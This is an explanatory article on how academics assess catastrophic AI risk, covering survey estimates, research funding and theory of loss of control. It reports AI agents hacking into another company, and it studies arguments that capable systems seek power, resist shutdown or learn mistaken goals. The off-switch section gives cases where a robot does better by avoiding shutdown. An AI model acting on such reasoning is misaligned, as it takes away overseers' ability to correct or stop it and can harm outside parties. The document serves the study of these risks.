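# Academic researchers and the assessment of catastrophic AI risk

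## What counts as catastrophic AI risk and how it can be studied

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale, such as more than a million deaths. Existential risk, the most extreme part of it, is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. These include the large language models behind chatbots and the agents that companies build on those models to act with little supervision.

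Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, voiced worries about catastrophic AI risk decades before anyone could test them. Governments took up the issue together in 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and commissioned a standing review of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). University researchers supply much of the work that such reviews draw on, and they disagree about how large the danger is and even about what exactly they are estimating.

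### Where the line falls

"Very large" has no fixed meaning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and counts existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) set it at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected. They also reserve "catastrophic" for disasters from which civilisation can recover, which excludes existential risks.

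Estimates of catastrophic risk depend on how "catastrophic" is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. It defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030 if current practice continues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by the research project AI Impacts, used a much higher threshold. It asked people who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals how likely AI is to cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was also 10%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio in *Nem csak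 a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

A million deaths must be more likely than extinction, even though the two results seem to suggest that the threshold makes no difference. The questions also differ in time frame, since one has a deadline five years away and the other has none. The respondents differ too, which alone can change an estimate substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a median answer in the 40–60% band to a lightly adapted version of the AI Impacts question, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023.

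A fairer comparison uses the same people and the same date. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked one panel about two levels of harm in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The two questions don't match exactly, because the first did not specify a pace of progress, but the panel considered the larger harm much less likely at either pace.

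Under the wording that Saeri and colleagues used, either a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses would qualify as catastrophic. The financial threshold is questionable. People in the United States reported nearly 21 billion dollars in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the Institute's median expert expects 70 billion in 2031 if AI advances rapidly. Losses of 100 billion dollars are therefore not far beyond what ordinary crime may soon cost, whereas a million deaths would be a much worse disaster. Saeri and colleagues concede that respondents may have focused on one kind of harm over others, and that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent, so their result doesn't mean that there are 18 separate one-in-ten chances of a million deaths. The 18 figures also can't be added together, because a single disaster could fall under several headings.

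Thresholds are also used outside surveys. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), which examines a safety policy of the AI company Anthropic, points out that there is no obvious reason to set the threshold for a catastrophe at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000. A developer has an incentive to argue for the higher number, because that could put its own system in a lower risk class and exempt it from stricter rules.

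### Routes to harm

Misuse is the most familiar route to catastrophe. People who already want to do harm use AI as a tool, for example to find weaknesses in the software that runs a power grid or to get help with a biological weapon. AI changes how much skill an attacker needs. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is hard to establish how far the remaining obstacles (materials, equipment and laboratory practice) would stop a novice.

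Loss of control needs no villain. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Three conditions have to hold together:

- The systems must be capable enough to undermine human control.
- They must have a tendency to use those capabilities in that way, whether because somebody directs them to or because training has left them with goals that their developers did not intend.
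- People must have deployed them where they have the access and permissions to do damage.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities. That judgement is already becoming outdated. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The episode falls far short of the definition, but the target was a real company rather than a laboratory mock-up.

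In the remaining route, governments, firms and individuals gradually hand decisions to AI systems, each time for sensible reasons, until people can no longer steer the result. This involves no attack or single moment of failure. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes the best-known case for this route. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), it traces the danger to "complex interactions between multiple societal systems", each of which drifts away from human influence. Saeri and colleagues summarise an argument of this kind: rulers and employers today need other people's labour, thinking and consent, so ordinary people can influence them by striking, taking their business elsewhere or voting. If AI can replace what those people provide, their influence weakens, even when every AI system does exactly what its owner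 wants.

The categories of catastrophic AI risk overlap. A model that helps to design a pathogen could count as a weapon used by people or as a dangerous capability, and the Delphi panel was given both categories. Gradual dependence on AI could also give AI systems the access that a sudden loss of control requires.

### No frequency to measure

No AI system has killed a million people or permanently disempowered humanity. That is good news, and it is also the central problem of method. Insurers and epidemiologists estimate rare disasters from how often they have happened before. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, could do this for large natural pandemics. They counted four in the past hundred years and turned that into a chance of at least one in the next ten:

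1 − (1 − 4/100)¹⁰ ≈ 0.335, or about 34%.

Even with that anchor, the group's six forecasters ranged from 10% to 30%.

No AI catastrophe has occurred so far, but a few years without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If every year since then had carried the same independent chance *p* of a catastrophe, the probability of four years without one would be (1 − *p*)⁴, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 53%. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only a yearly risk above about 53%, which hardly anyone has proposed. The assumption of a constant risk is also wrong, since the systems of 2026 can do things that those of 2022 could not. Counting past events fails altogether for extinction, because no one would be left to record it.

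In a September 2026 interview, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, called a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). The two remarks are compatible because an estimate of this kind expresses a degree of belief rather than a measurement.

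Researchers can break the question into parts on which evidence exists. For loss of control, the three conditions are natural parts to use. The probability of losing control is the chance that systems become capable enough, times the chance that capable systems then tend to undermine control, times the chance that people deploy such systems where they can succeed. This makes disagreement easier to locate, since two people with very different totals may differ on only one factor. The total is still imprecise. If each factor could be three times too high or too low, the product could be 27 times too high or too low.

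Researchers can study catastrophic AI risk using five kinds of evidence. Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions about how AI systems pursue goals, and therefore which assumptions a critic would need to dispute. Experiments show how particular models, or the people who use them, behave under controlled conditions. Observation of deployed systems shows which harms and near misses already occur. Expert judgement shows what informed people believe and how widely they disagree. Researchers can collect it through a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the others' reasons. Synthesis, the systematic weighing of existing studies, shows where different kinds of evidence agree and where a claim rests on only one kind.

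Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity, but the case for dangers from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The evidence is therefore most limited for the risks that could cause the most harm. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because a rule made too early may be useless or harmful, while one that waits for proof may come after the damage.

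### Who does the research

An academic researcher is someone who holds a post at a university or at a research institute closely tied to one. The category matters because a researcher's employer affects what they gain from a finding, whether it is published and which AI systems they can examine.

Universities reward academics for publishing papers that others can check, and academics' salaries do not depend on selling a model, though they have reasons to prefer novel results and topics that attract grants. Their main weakness is limited access to leading models and to information about them. Developing such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more than a university can afford to spend on independent replication. Companies also withhold much of what they know about their training data and internal tests, and they use systems internally that are more capable than any they offer the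 public.

Company researchers can see more of this material, but their employers may lose customers by delaying a release for more testing, and also have a say in what their staff publish. Limited publishing affects the surveys too, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through papers at six conferences and journals. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their employers publish there less and less.

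Independent nonprofits such as Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI development, can work faster than a university department and publish without waiting for a journal. But they depend on donors, and often have a mission that shapes the questions they ask. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test models and can sometimes get access that developers refuse to outsiders. But they answer to ministers, and confidentiality can prevent them from publishing some of what they learn.

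In practice the groups overlap. Bengio holds posts at his university, at the research institute Mila and at the nonprofit LawZero. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists the economist Anton Korinek under both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Its other co-authors include professors at Oxford, Toronto and Berkeley and staff of OpenAI and Microsoft. Eleven of the 24 members of the *International AI Safety Report*'s writing group gave a university as their affiliation. Most of the others came from nonprofits and think tanks, and none came from a company that develops leading models, though several such companies reviewed drafts.

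The "experts" in a headline may include people who are not academics. *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, published by IDM, reports that the 272 people on the Delphi panel came from universities, industry, government and civil society. Two of them worked for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which also paid for the study and reviewed its design, although Saeri and colleagues state that the bank had no influence on how they collected, analysed or reported the data.

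## How university research on AI risk is organised and funded

Twenty years ago, researchers who wanted to study catastrophic AI risk at a university struggled to find a salary and a department that accepted the subject as its own. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that academic funders preferred topics with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and early work on AI risk had none of these. Private donors therefore paid for special institutes. Most new papers on AI safety now come from researchers with no visible tie to those institutes or their donors.

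### Institutes inside and outside universities

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2005. The journalist Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that its first funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of that gift paid for a few researchers for three years.

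At first, FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central after Bostrom began a book about existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012 and set up a team on AI governance in 2017. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff.

Oxford shut the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024. According to the institute's closing statement, the Faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg, who had worked there since 2006, blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He says it took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

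Oxford has said little publicly about the reasons for its decision. Its statement mentions regular reviews of how best to structure research and acknowledges FHI's contribution to the field. Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute. He had also asked whether the decision was related to a racist email he wrote in 1996, which became public in January 2023, and the university told him it was not. Oxford has not contradicted this account.

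FHI caused some of its own trouble. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and in his letter accused Bostrom of putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thinks the philosophers wanted much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world.

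The available accounts tend to favour FHI's side. Sandberg warns that his history is not impartial, the faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, and the magazine that published Ough's article takes money from Open Philanthropy, which was FHI's largest donor. The institute's subject alone probably didn't cause its closure. Ough points out that the Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on very large questions but in a more conventionally academic way, coped with the same faculty.

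The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge in 2012. It is one of three research centres in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, and studies nuclear war, biological threats and climate change as well as AI. Covering several risks gives a centre like this more than one reason to exist, but may leave few people to work on each. A 2025 headcount of organisations working on AI safety listed CSER as having the equivalent of three full-time staff.

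CSER's position has been precarious too. Its 2024 job advertisement, *Director (Fixed term)*, offered the directorship for one year only, to allow time to make the case for a permanent post. The political scientist S. M. Amadae, who works on nuclear war and collective action as well as AI, took the job in March 2025, according to the institute's profile *Sonja Amadae*. She was still director in May 2026, as the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* shows. CSER says on its fundraising page, *Support us*, that none of its work would be possible without donors.

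The computer scientist Stuart Russell set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a technical centre at Berkeley, in 2016, and Open Philanthropy gave it $5.6 million. One of its central research questions is how a machine can learn what people want when nobody has written it down in full. A computer-science department can judge such work by its usual standards, and doctoral students leave with a degree that employers outside the field recognise. CHAI therefore fits among computer scientists much more easily than FHI did among philosophers. It had about ten full-time researchers in 2025.

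In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit outside the university system, to develop AI that does not act as an agent. He kept his academic posts. LawZero had about ten staff in its first year.

A nonprofit can avoid some of the university restrictions that FHI faced at Oxford. FHI's AI governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI, was offered philanthropic money to expand it. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. A nonprofit can hire such people directly, but its staff have less financial security than tenured professors because they may lose their salaries when a grant runs out.

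### How much research there is

Counts of AI safety papers range from a few hundred to tens of thousands for roughly the same years, partly because people search different publications and partly because they define "safety" differently.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a very broad definition of safety research. It trained a machine-learning model to pick out safety articles from a database of hundreds of millions of publications. *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that ETO found about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most. Tsinghua University in Beijing, in fifth place, was the only organisation in the top ten from outside the United States. When ETO counted only highly cited articles, Carnegie Mellon came first, and Oxford and the Chinese Academy of Sciences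 entered the top ten. The data leave out articles published only in Chinese, so they probably understate China's contribution.

The prominent research clusters in an earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples that a model learns from. This suggests that the definition covers real problems that few people would call catastrophic risks.

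The two editions also show how unreliable such numbers are. The American share of safety articles was 40% for 2017–2022 and 30% for 2018–2023, although the periods share five of their six years. The American count rose from about 12,000 articles to 13,500, while the worldwide total rose from 30,000 to 45,000. The true American share can't have fallen that much in one year, so the more likely explanation is a change in the database or in how ETO assigns articles to countries.

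A narrower count covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into four classes, including separate classes for the safety of advanced AI, fairness and general reliability. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The count includes only 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, while ETO counted 45,000 over a period one year longer.

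Even in this narrower class, most papers are not about catastrophe. The largest topic, with 657 papers, is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another 457 are on alignment training, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend. There are 55 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, and three on biological risk. Together with the few on controlling untrustworthy AI, deliberately misaligned test models, and strategy and forecasting, these make 114 papers, about 5% of the safety class and 0.2% of all accepted conference papers. The boundary is blurry, because interpretability research might one day reveal a deceptive model. Conference proceedings also miss much of the work on catastrophe, which often appears as reports, preprints or blog posts.

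In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) limited their comparison to generative AI research at five leading companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They found papers by keyword, mostly in an open database, took Anthropic's and OpenAI's from the companies' websites, and used a language model to help classify them. They use "safety and reliability" to cover a product's whole life, including privacy, bias and factual errors after release.

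The study reports 1,178 safety and reliability papers out of 9,439 generative AI papers, but the total seems to be wrong. The breakdown gives 6,104 generative AI papers from the universities and 2,157 from the companies, which makes 8,261. The difference is exactly 1,178, so the reported total appears to count the safety and reliability papers twice. On the corrected total, they make up about 14% of the papers rather than 12%.

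| Count | Research covered | What "safety" includes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | Anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, fairness included | About 2% |
| Three conferences | Papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Safety of advanced AI, without fairness or general reliability | 4.2% overall, 8.3% in 2026 |
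| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions, January 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability before and after release | About 14% |

The figures in the table could support calling the field either tiny or thriving. They use different definitions and denominators, so they can't show that safety research grew from 2% to 14%. The conference series is better evidence of growth because it uses the same method throughout.

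Estimates of how many people work on AI safety depend on who is counted. A 2025 headcount found the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff at AI safety organisations worldwide, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly a fifth of the technical staff worked in university groups. An academic objected that the method misses researchers who work on safety without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation. The method can also overcount. It counted 25 staff at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps only a quarter of them worked on the most advanced AI.

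### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has dominated private funding. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the safety papers at the three conferences. The next most common philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in ten and eight.

A single donor can greatly increase an institute's funding, as Open Philanthropy did at FHI. Between 2005 and 2016, FHI received roughly £4.4 million, about 60% of it from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy then gave more than three times that amount in two grants, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI also won €2 million in public funding from the European Research Council.

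CSER has also received money from several donors. By June 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it more than $200,000, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

Governments have become large funders since 2023. A tally of published grants and programmes up to mid-2026 includes about $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute, $74 million from ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, $36.5 million from Canada, $20 million from the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million from Australia. Much of this money does not reach universities, because the British institute spends part of its budget on its own staff and tests. Public funding also reflects government priorities. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American counterpart became the Center for AI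 Standards and Innovation.

Companies provide both money and staff time. Google DeepMind staff contributed to 107 safety papers at the three conferences but led only 42 of them. OpenAI staff contributed to 74 and Anthropic staff to 51. Many of these papers are collaborations in which somebody outside the company did most of the work and a company researcher advised. Companies also run fellowships for early-career researchers. Some of the firms that fund research on AI risk do not build leading models. For example, Amlin gave FHI about £0.9 million, and a bank paid for the Delphi study of 24 AI risks.

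Because the field depends on a few rich donors, it is vulnerable when one of them fails, as happened in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, gave $18.7 million in named AI safety grants between February and August that year. Ough describes FHI staff and their neighbours travelling back and forth to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning to give away much more. His company collapsed that autumn, the grants stopped, and some recipients had to pay money back.

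### How money shapes the question

A funder can ask for particular work. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director, and a European Union project paid for work on human enhancement. Sandberg says the team did the work the grant required while trying to keep time for the questions it cared about. He quotes a complaint from that period that, without unrestricted money, the institute had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work.

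Amlin's funding also influenced what FHI studied. This kind of influence is easy to see because the research question is written into the contract. The company wanted to know whether insurers that all rely on the same imperfect disaster models could fail together, as banks had in the financial crisis. FHI worked on this from 2013 and produced a scoring system for the risk in 2015. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to other researchers at Oxford.

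Open Philanthropy's large grants were much less restrictive, letting FHI expand as it thought best and researchers start their own groups. But Sandberg also describes the foundation as aligned with FHI's mission. A donor that looks for researchers who already share its concerns does not need to tell them what to conclude. By funding their jobs, it increases the share of the profession that holds its view without changing any of their minds.

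Doctoral scholarships can shape research long after the grant has ended. In 2018 FHI began to fund Oxford doctoral students whose work closely matched its core topics. They came from law, engineering, zoology and clinical medicine, among other subjects. A zoologist who spends several years on engineered pandemics will probably apply for jobs in that area and may later supervise students in it.

Universities constrain the research institutes they host, sometimes unintentionally. FHI's appointment panels included members of other faculties, so candidates had to be able to explain their work to academics outside their field. The 2018 grant was the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history, but it did not bring control over appointments, and limits on administration and hiring meant that FHI never spent a large part of it. FHI then asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's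 vice-chancellor for more autonomy, a move that staff told Ough was badly received.

In a joint appointment, the second employer offers colleagues, information and access to models as well as pay. An economist like Korinek, who is affiliated with both a university and Anthropic, can study questions that an outsider couldn't answer, but may need permission to publish the results. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically involve tightly restricted access and company approval before publication, but they give no figures for how common these terms are.

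Researchers without a joint appointment can still be influenced by the prospect of a company job. Jan Leike worked at FHI, became head of alignment at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues observe that academics "constantly" move to company laboratories and back, though they base this on hiring decisions in general, not on a count. A doctoral student who hopes to make the same move has reason to pick problems that the companies find useful, and perhaps to avoid attacking a likely employer in public. This influence is plausible, but readers can't detect it from a paper's funding sources.

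### How independent the research is

Critics make two opposite complaints about this funding: that company money and jobs soften criticism of the industry, and that donors who fear extinction have made academics take the risk of extinction too seriously. Strauss and colleagues make a version of both, arguing that "commercial incentives and 'x-risk' ideology" shape research priorities ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).

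Strauss and colleagues draw their evidence about companies from what the companies publish. Only about 4% of the companies' generative AI papers deal with areas they consider high-risk after release, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and manipulation of users. After dividing each paper among its authors' institutions, they counted the equivalent of eight papers on misinformation from the companies and 53 from the universities, although the universities produced only a little over twice as many generative AI papers overall. The number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back results for competitive reasons.

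This is decent evidence that companies neglect questions whose answers could hurt their products. It is much weaker evidence about academics. The universities devoted about 6% of their papers to the same high-risk areas, and if commercial pressure were the main reason for the neglect, their share should have been much higher. The low share may be partly because outsiders lack data on how people use deployed systems, and partly because a keyword search of titles and abstracts misses papers that use other words. A direct test would compare academics working on the same question with and without company money.

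The companies in the sample published fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the universities, but their papers were cited more often, about 120,000 times compared with 79,000. That is an average of 78 citations per company paper and 22 per university paper. Academics who build on the most cited work will often be working on problems that a company chose, even if they have never taken its money.

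Researchers with company ties sometimes publish alarming conclusions, as in the 2026 paper on automating AI research, which has several such authors. This is some evidence against the idea that industry salaries keep researchers from speaking out. It isn't decisive, because a company may prefer a warning about how powerful future AI could become to a study of the harm its current chatbot does to customers.

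At least some of the concern about existential risk spread from universities to AI companies. Bostrom was already writing about existential risks at the beginning of the century. In 2011, when DeepMind was a new company, its co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference where participants received an early draft of *Superintelligence*. It therefore looks doubtful that the concern spread through the companies first and reached universities later, through centres such as CHAI, as Strauss and colleagues argue.

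The dates also help to answer the claim that donors bought the academics' opinions. FHI's staff had been discussing existential risk from AI for years before Open Philanthropy made its grants, and Sandberg says that the institute's funding rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*. FHI's researchers were therefore not writing to order, but the selection effect remains, because a foundation can make a minority view more common in the field by funding jobs for people who already hold it.

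How far one donor dominates depends on which research is counted. In 2026 only 150 of the 954 conference safety papers with available full text had a link to any safety organisation or funder on a list compiled for the count. The list is incomplete and the search misses about a tenth of affiliations, but most of the papers still seem to have come from people whom these organisations and donors neither employed nor paid. The overall figure is a poor guide to the donors' importance for research on catastrophic risk, because most of the papers are about interpretability, training methods and robustness. The hundred or so on dangerous capabilities, scheming and similar topics could depend far more on the same few funders without changing the overall figure much.

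Donors can also be defended on the grounds that academic funders show a bias of their own if they avoid a subject because it has no home discipline. A foundation that pays for the subject may then bring research as a whole closer to balance. This is a good argument for funding the first institute, but it weakens as one funder pays for more of the people qualified to disagree.

Research on AI risk is hard to sort by motive. Jan Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method began as work on alignment, but it also helped make chatbots good enough to sell. A paper that improves it could come from a researcher who worries about extinction, one who wants a better product, or one with both motives. The number of alignment papers could therefore rise without showing which motive is more common.

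Some philanthropic funders also have ties to AI companies. Tallinn co-founded CSER because of his concern about existential risk, and he was also an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Elon Musk donated to FHI and now owns an AI company. A rule that required academics to declare company money but not philanthropic gifts would miss gifts from donors who have a stake in AI companies.

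People who measure the field have their own funders and aims. Strauss and colleagues belong to a project that campaigns for AI companies to disclose more, and their main recommendation is more disclosure. The Omidyar Network and two other foundations fund the project. ETO is part of a Georgetown research centre that began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. These affiliations do not make the numbers wrong. Strauss and colleagues published their data, code and breakdown, so readers can add up the columns themselves and notice the apparent double count.

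## Theoretical arguments about loss of control

Academics can do theoretical work on loss of control without access to an AI company's models, and they did much of it before there were capable systems to test. In a radio talk in 1951, Alan Turing considered whether people could keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at the right moments. Most later theory concerns whether a very capable AI system would tend to prevent people from turning it off, and whether a different design could remove that tendency.

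### The informal argument

The best-known argument draws on the work of Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. It runs as follows:

1. A very capable AI system could have almost any final goal.
2. Staying switched on and gaining resources would help a system to achieve most final goals.
3. A very capable system will therefore probably try to stay switched on and gain resources, even at people's expense.
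4. Developers cannot reliably give a system the goal they intend, or tell whether they have succeeded.
5. A very capable system with a wrong goal is therefore likely to take control away from people.

The first premise, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence, by which he means skill at finding means to an end, doesn't limit what the end can be. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of a superintelligence that wants nothing more than to dance the Macarena. He grants the premise for the sake of argument, but thinks it fair to doubt that a system must have desires at all. He also thinks it fair to suppose that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want.

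The first of these doubts has become less important as companies build agents. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) accepts that a language model on its own isn't much of an agent, but he expects developers to keep building agents because these can replace human labour.

Steps 2 and 3 together make up Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is a means to another goal, and it is convergent if it serves most final goals. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, self-improvement, better technology and resources. Russell illustrates survival with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. Even if the robot doesn't fear death, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

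Step 4 rests partly on experience with simple systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes two ways a goal can go wrong. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In an example from 2017, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Second, a goal may fit the training environment but fail elsewhere. In an example from 2022, an agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

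Russell's example, which Thorstad quotes, shows why capability makes such mistakes worse. In it, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and within weeks it has given every living person several tumours to test treatments. The agent with the bucket made a similar mistake but could harm only a few simulated plants.

The informal argument concerns systems that pursue their own goals against people's interests, so it does not cover gradual disempowerment, in which each system may do what its owner wants.

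### The off-switch game

A robot that is unsure what people want may have a reason to let them switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed this with a simple model. Russell was one of the authors. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for a person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action and has three choices:

- It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it.
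- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means that it proposes the action and waits while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average, so the robot would do better to switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, more than either alternative.

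The robot gains from deferring because the person knows something it does not. If the person presses the switch, the action was probably bad, and a robot that cares only about the person's interests loses nothing by stopping. For the same reason, it usually helps to look at free information before making a decision.

People also make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

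0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

Switching off is better than deferring once *e* rises above 6/14, or about 0.43. At *e* = 0.5 the person's decision is no more accurate than a coin toss, and deferring is worth −1.

A robot that is more confident the action is good tolerates fewer mistakes. In the table, only this confidence varies, and the values stay at +10 and −20.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring is best while *e* is below |
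|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never strictly best |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring to a person who judges perfectly, and it loses 10*e* on average by deferring to one who can err. If the robot is certain but wrong, it will bypass the person who could have corrected it.

An AI system is sometimes right to ignore a person's attempt to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Because the car knows what it should do and the toddler does not, putting an off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. In their model of human error, people err mostly when little is at stake. This favours deferring to the person more than a fixed error rate would, because the person is then less likely to miss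 a disaster than to block a modest benefit.

Developers can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible. A robot with no idea what people want can't choose useful actions to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that needless uncertainty makes a robot less valuable, with a sharper drop when it has more options. They also acknowledge that in their model the robot can learn only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

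Later papers weaken the result further. In the original game, the person knows what the action is worth, but in practice people often can't see everything an AI system sees. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), from Russell's centre at Berkeley, gives each side information the other lacks. Even when the person is perfectly rational, a robot that is helping them sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. For example, if the robot has checked that an action is safe, but the person hasn't seen the check and would refuse, the robot may do better to act than to wait. More communication never lowers their shared payoff, but a limited channel can make the robot defer less often.

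*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two other reasons why an uncertain system might not defer to a person. It may not value learning, or it may value learning but doubt that the person's decision will reveal their real preferences.

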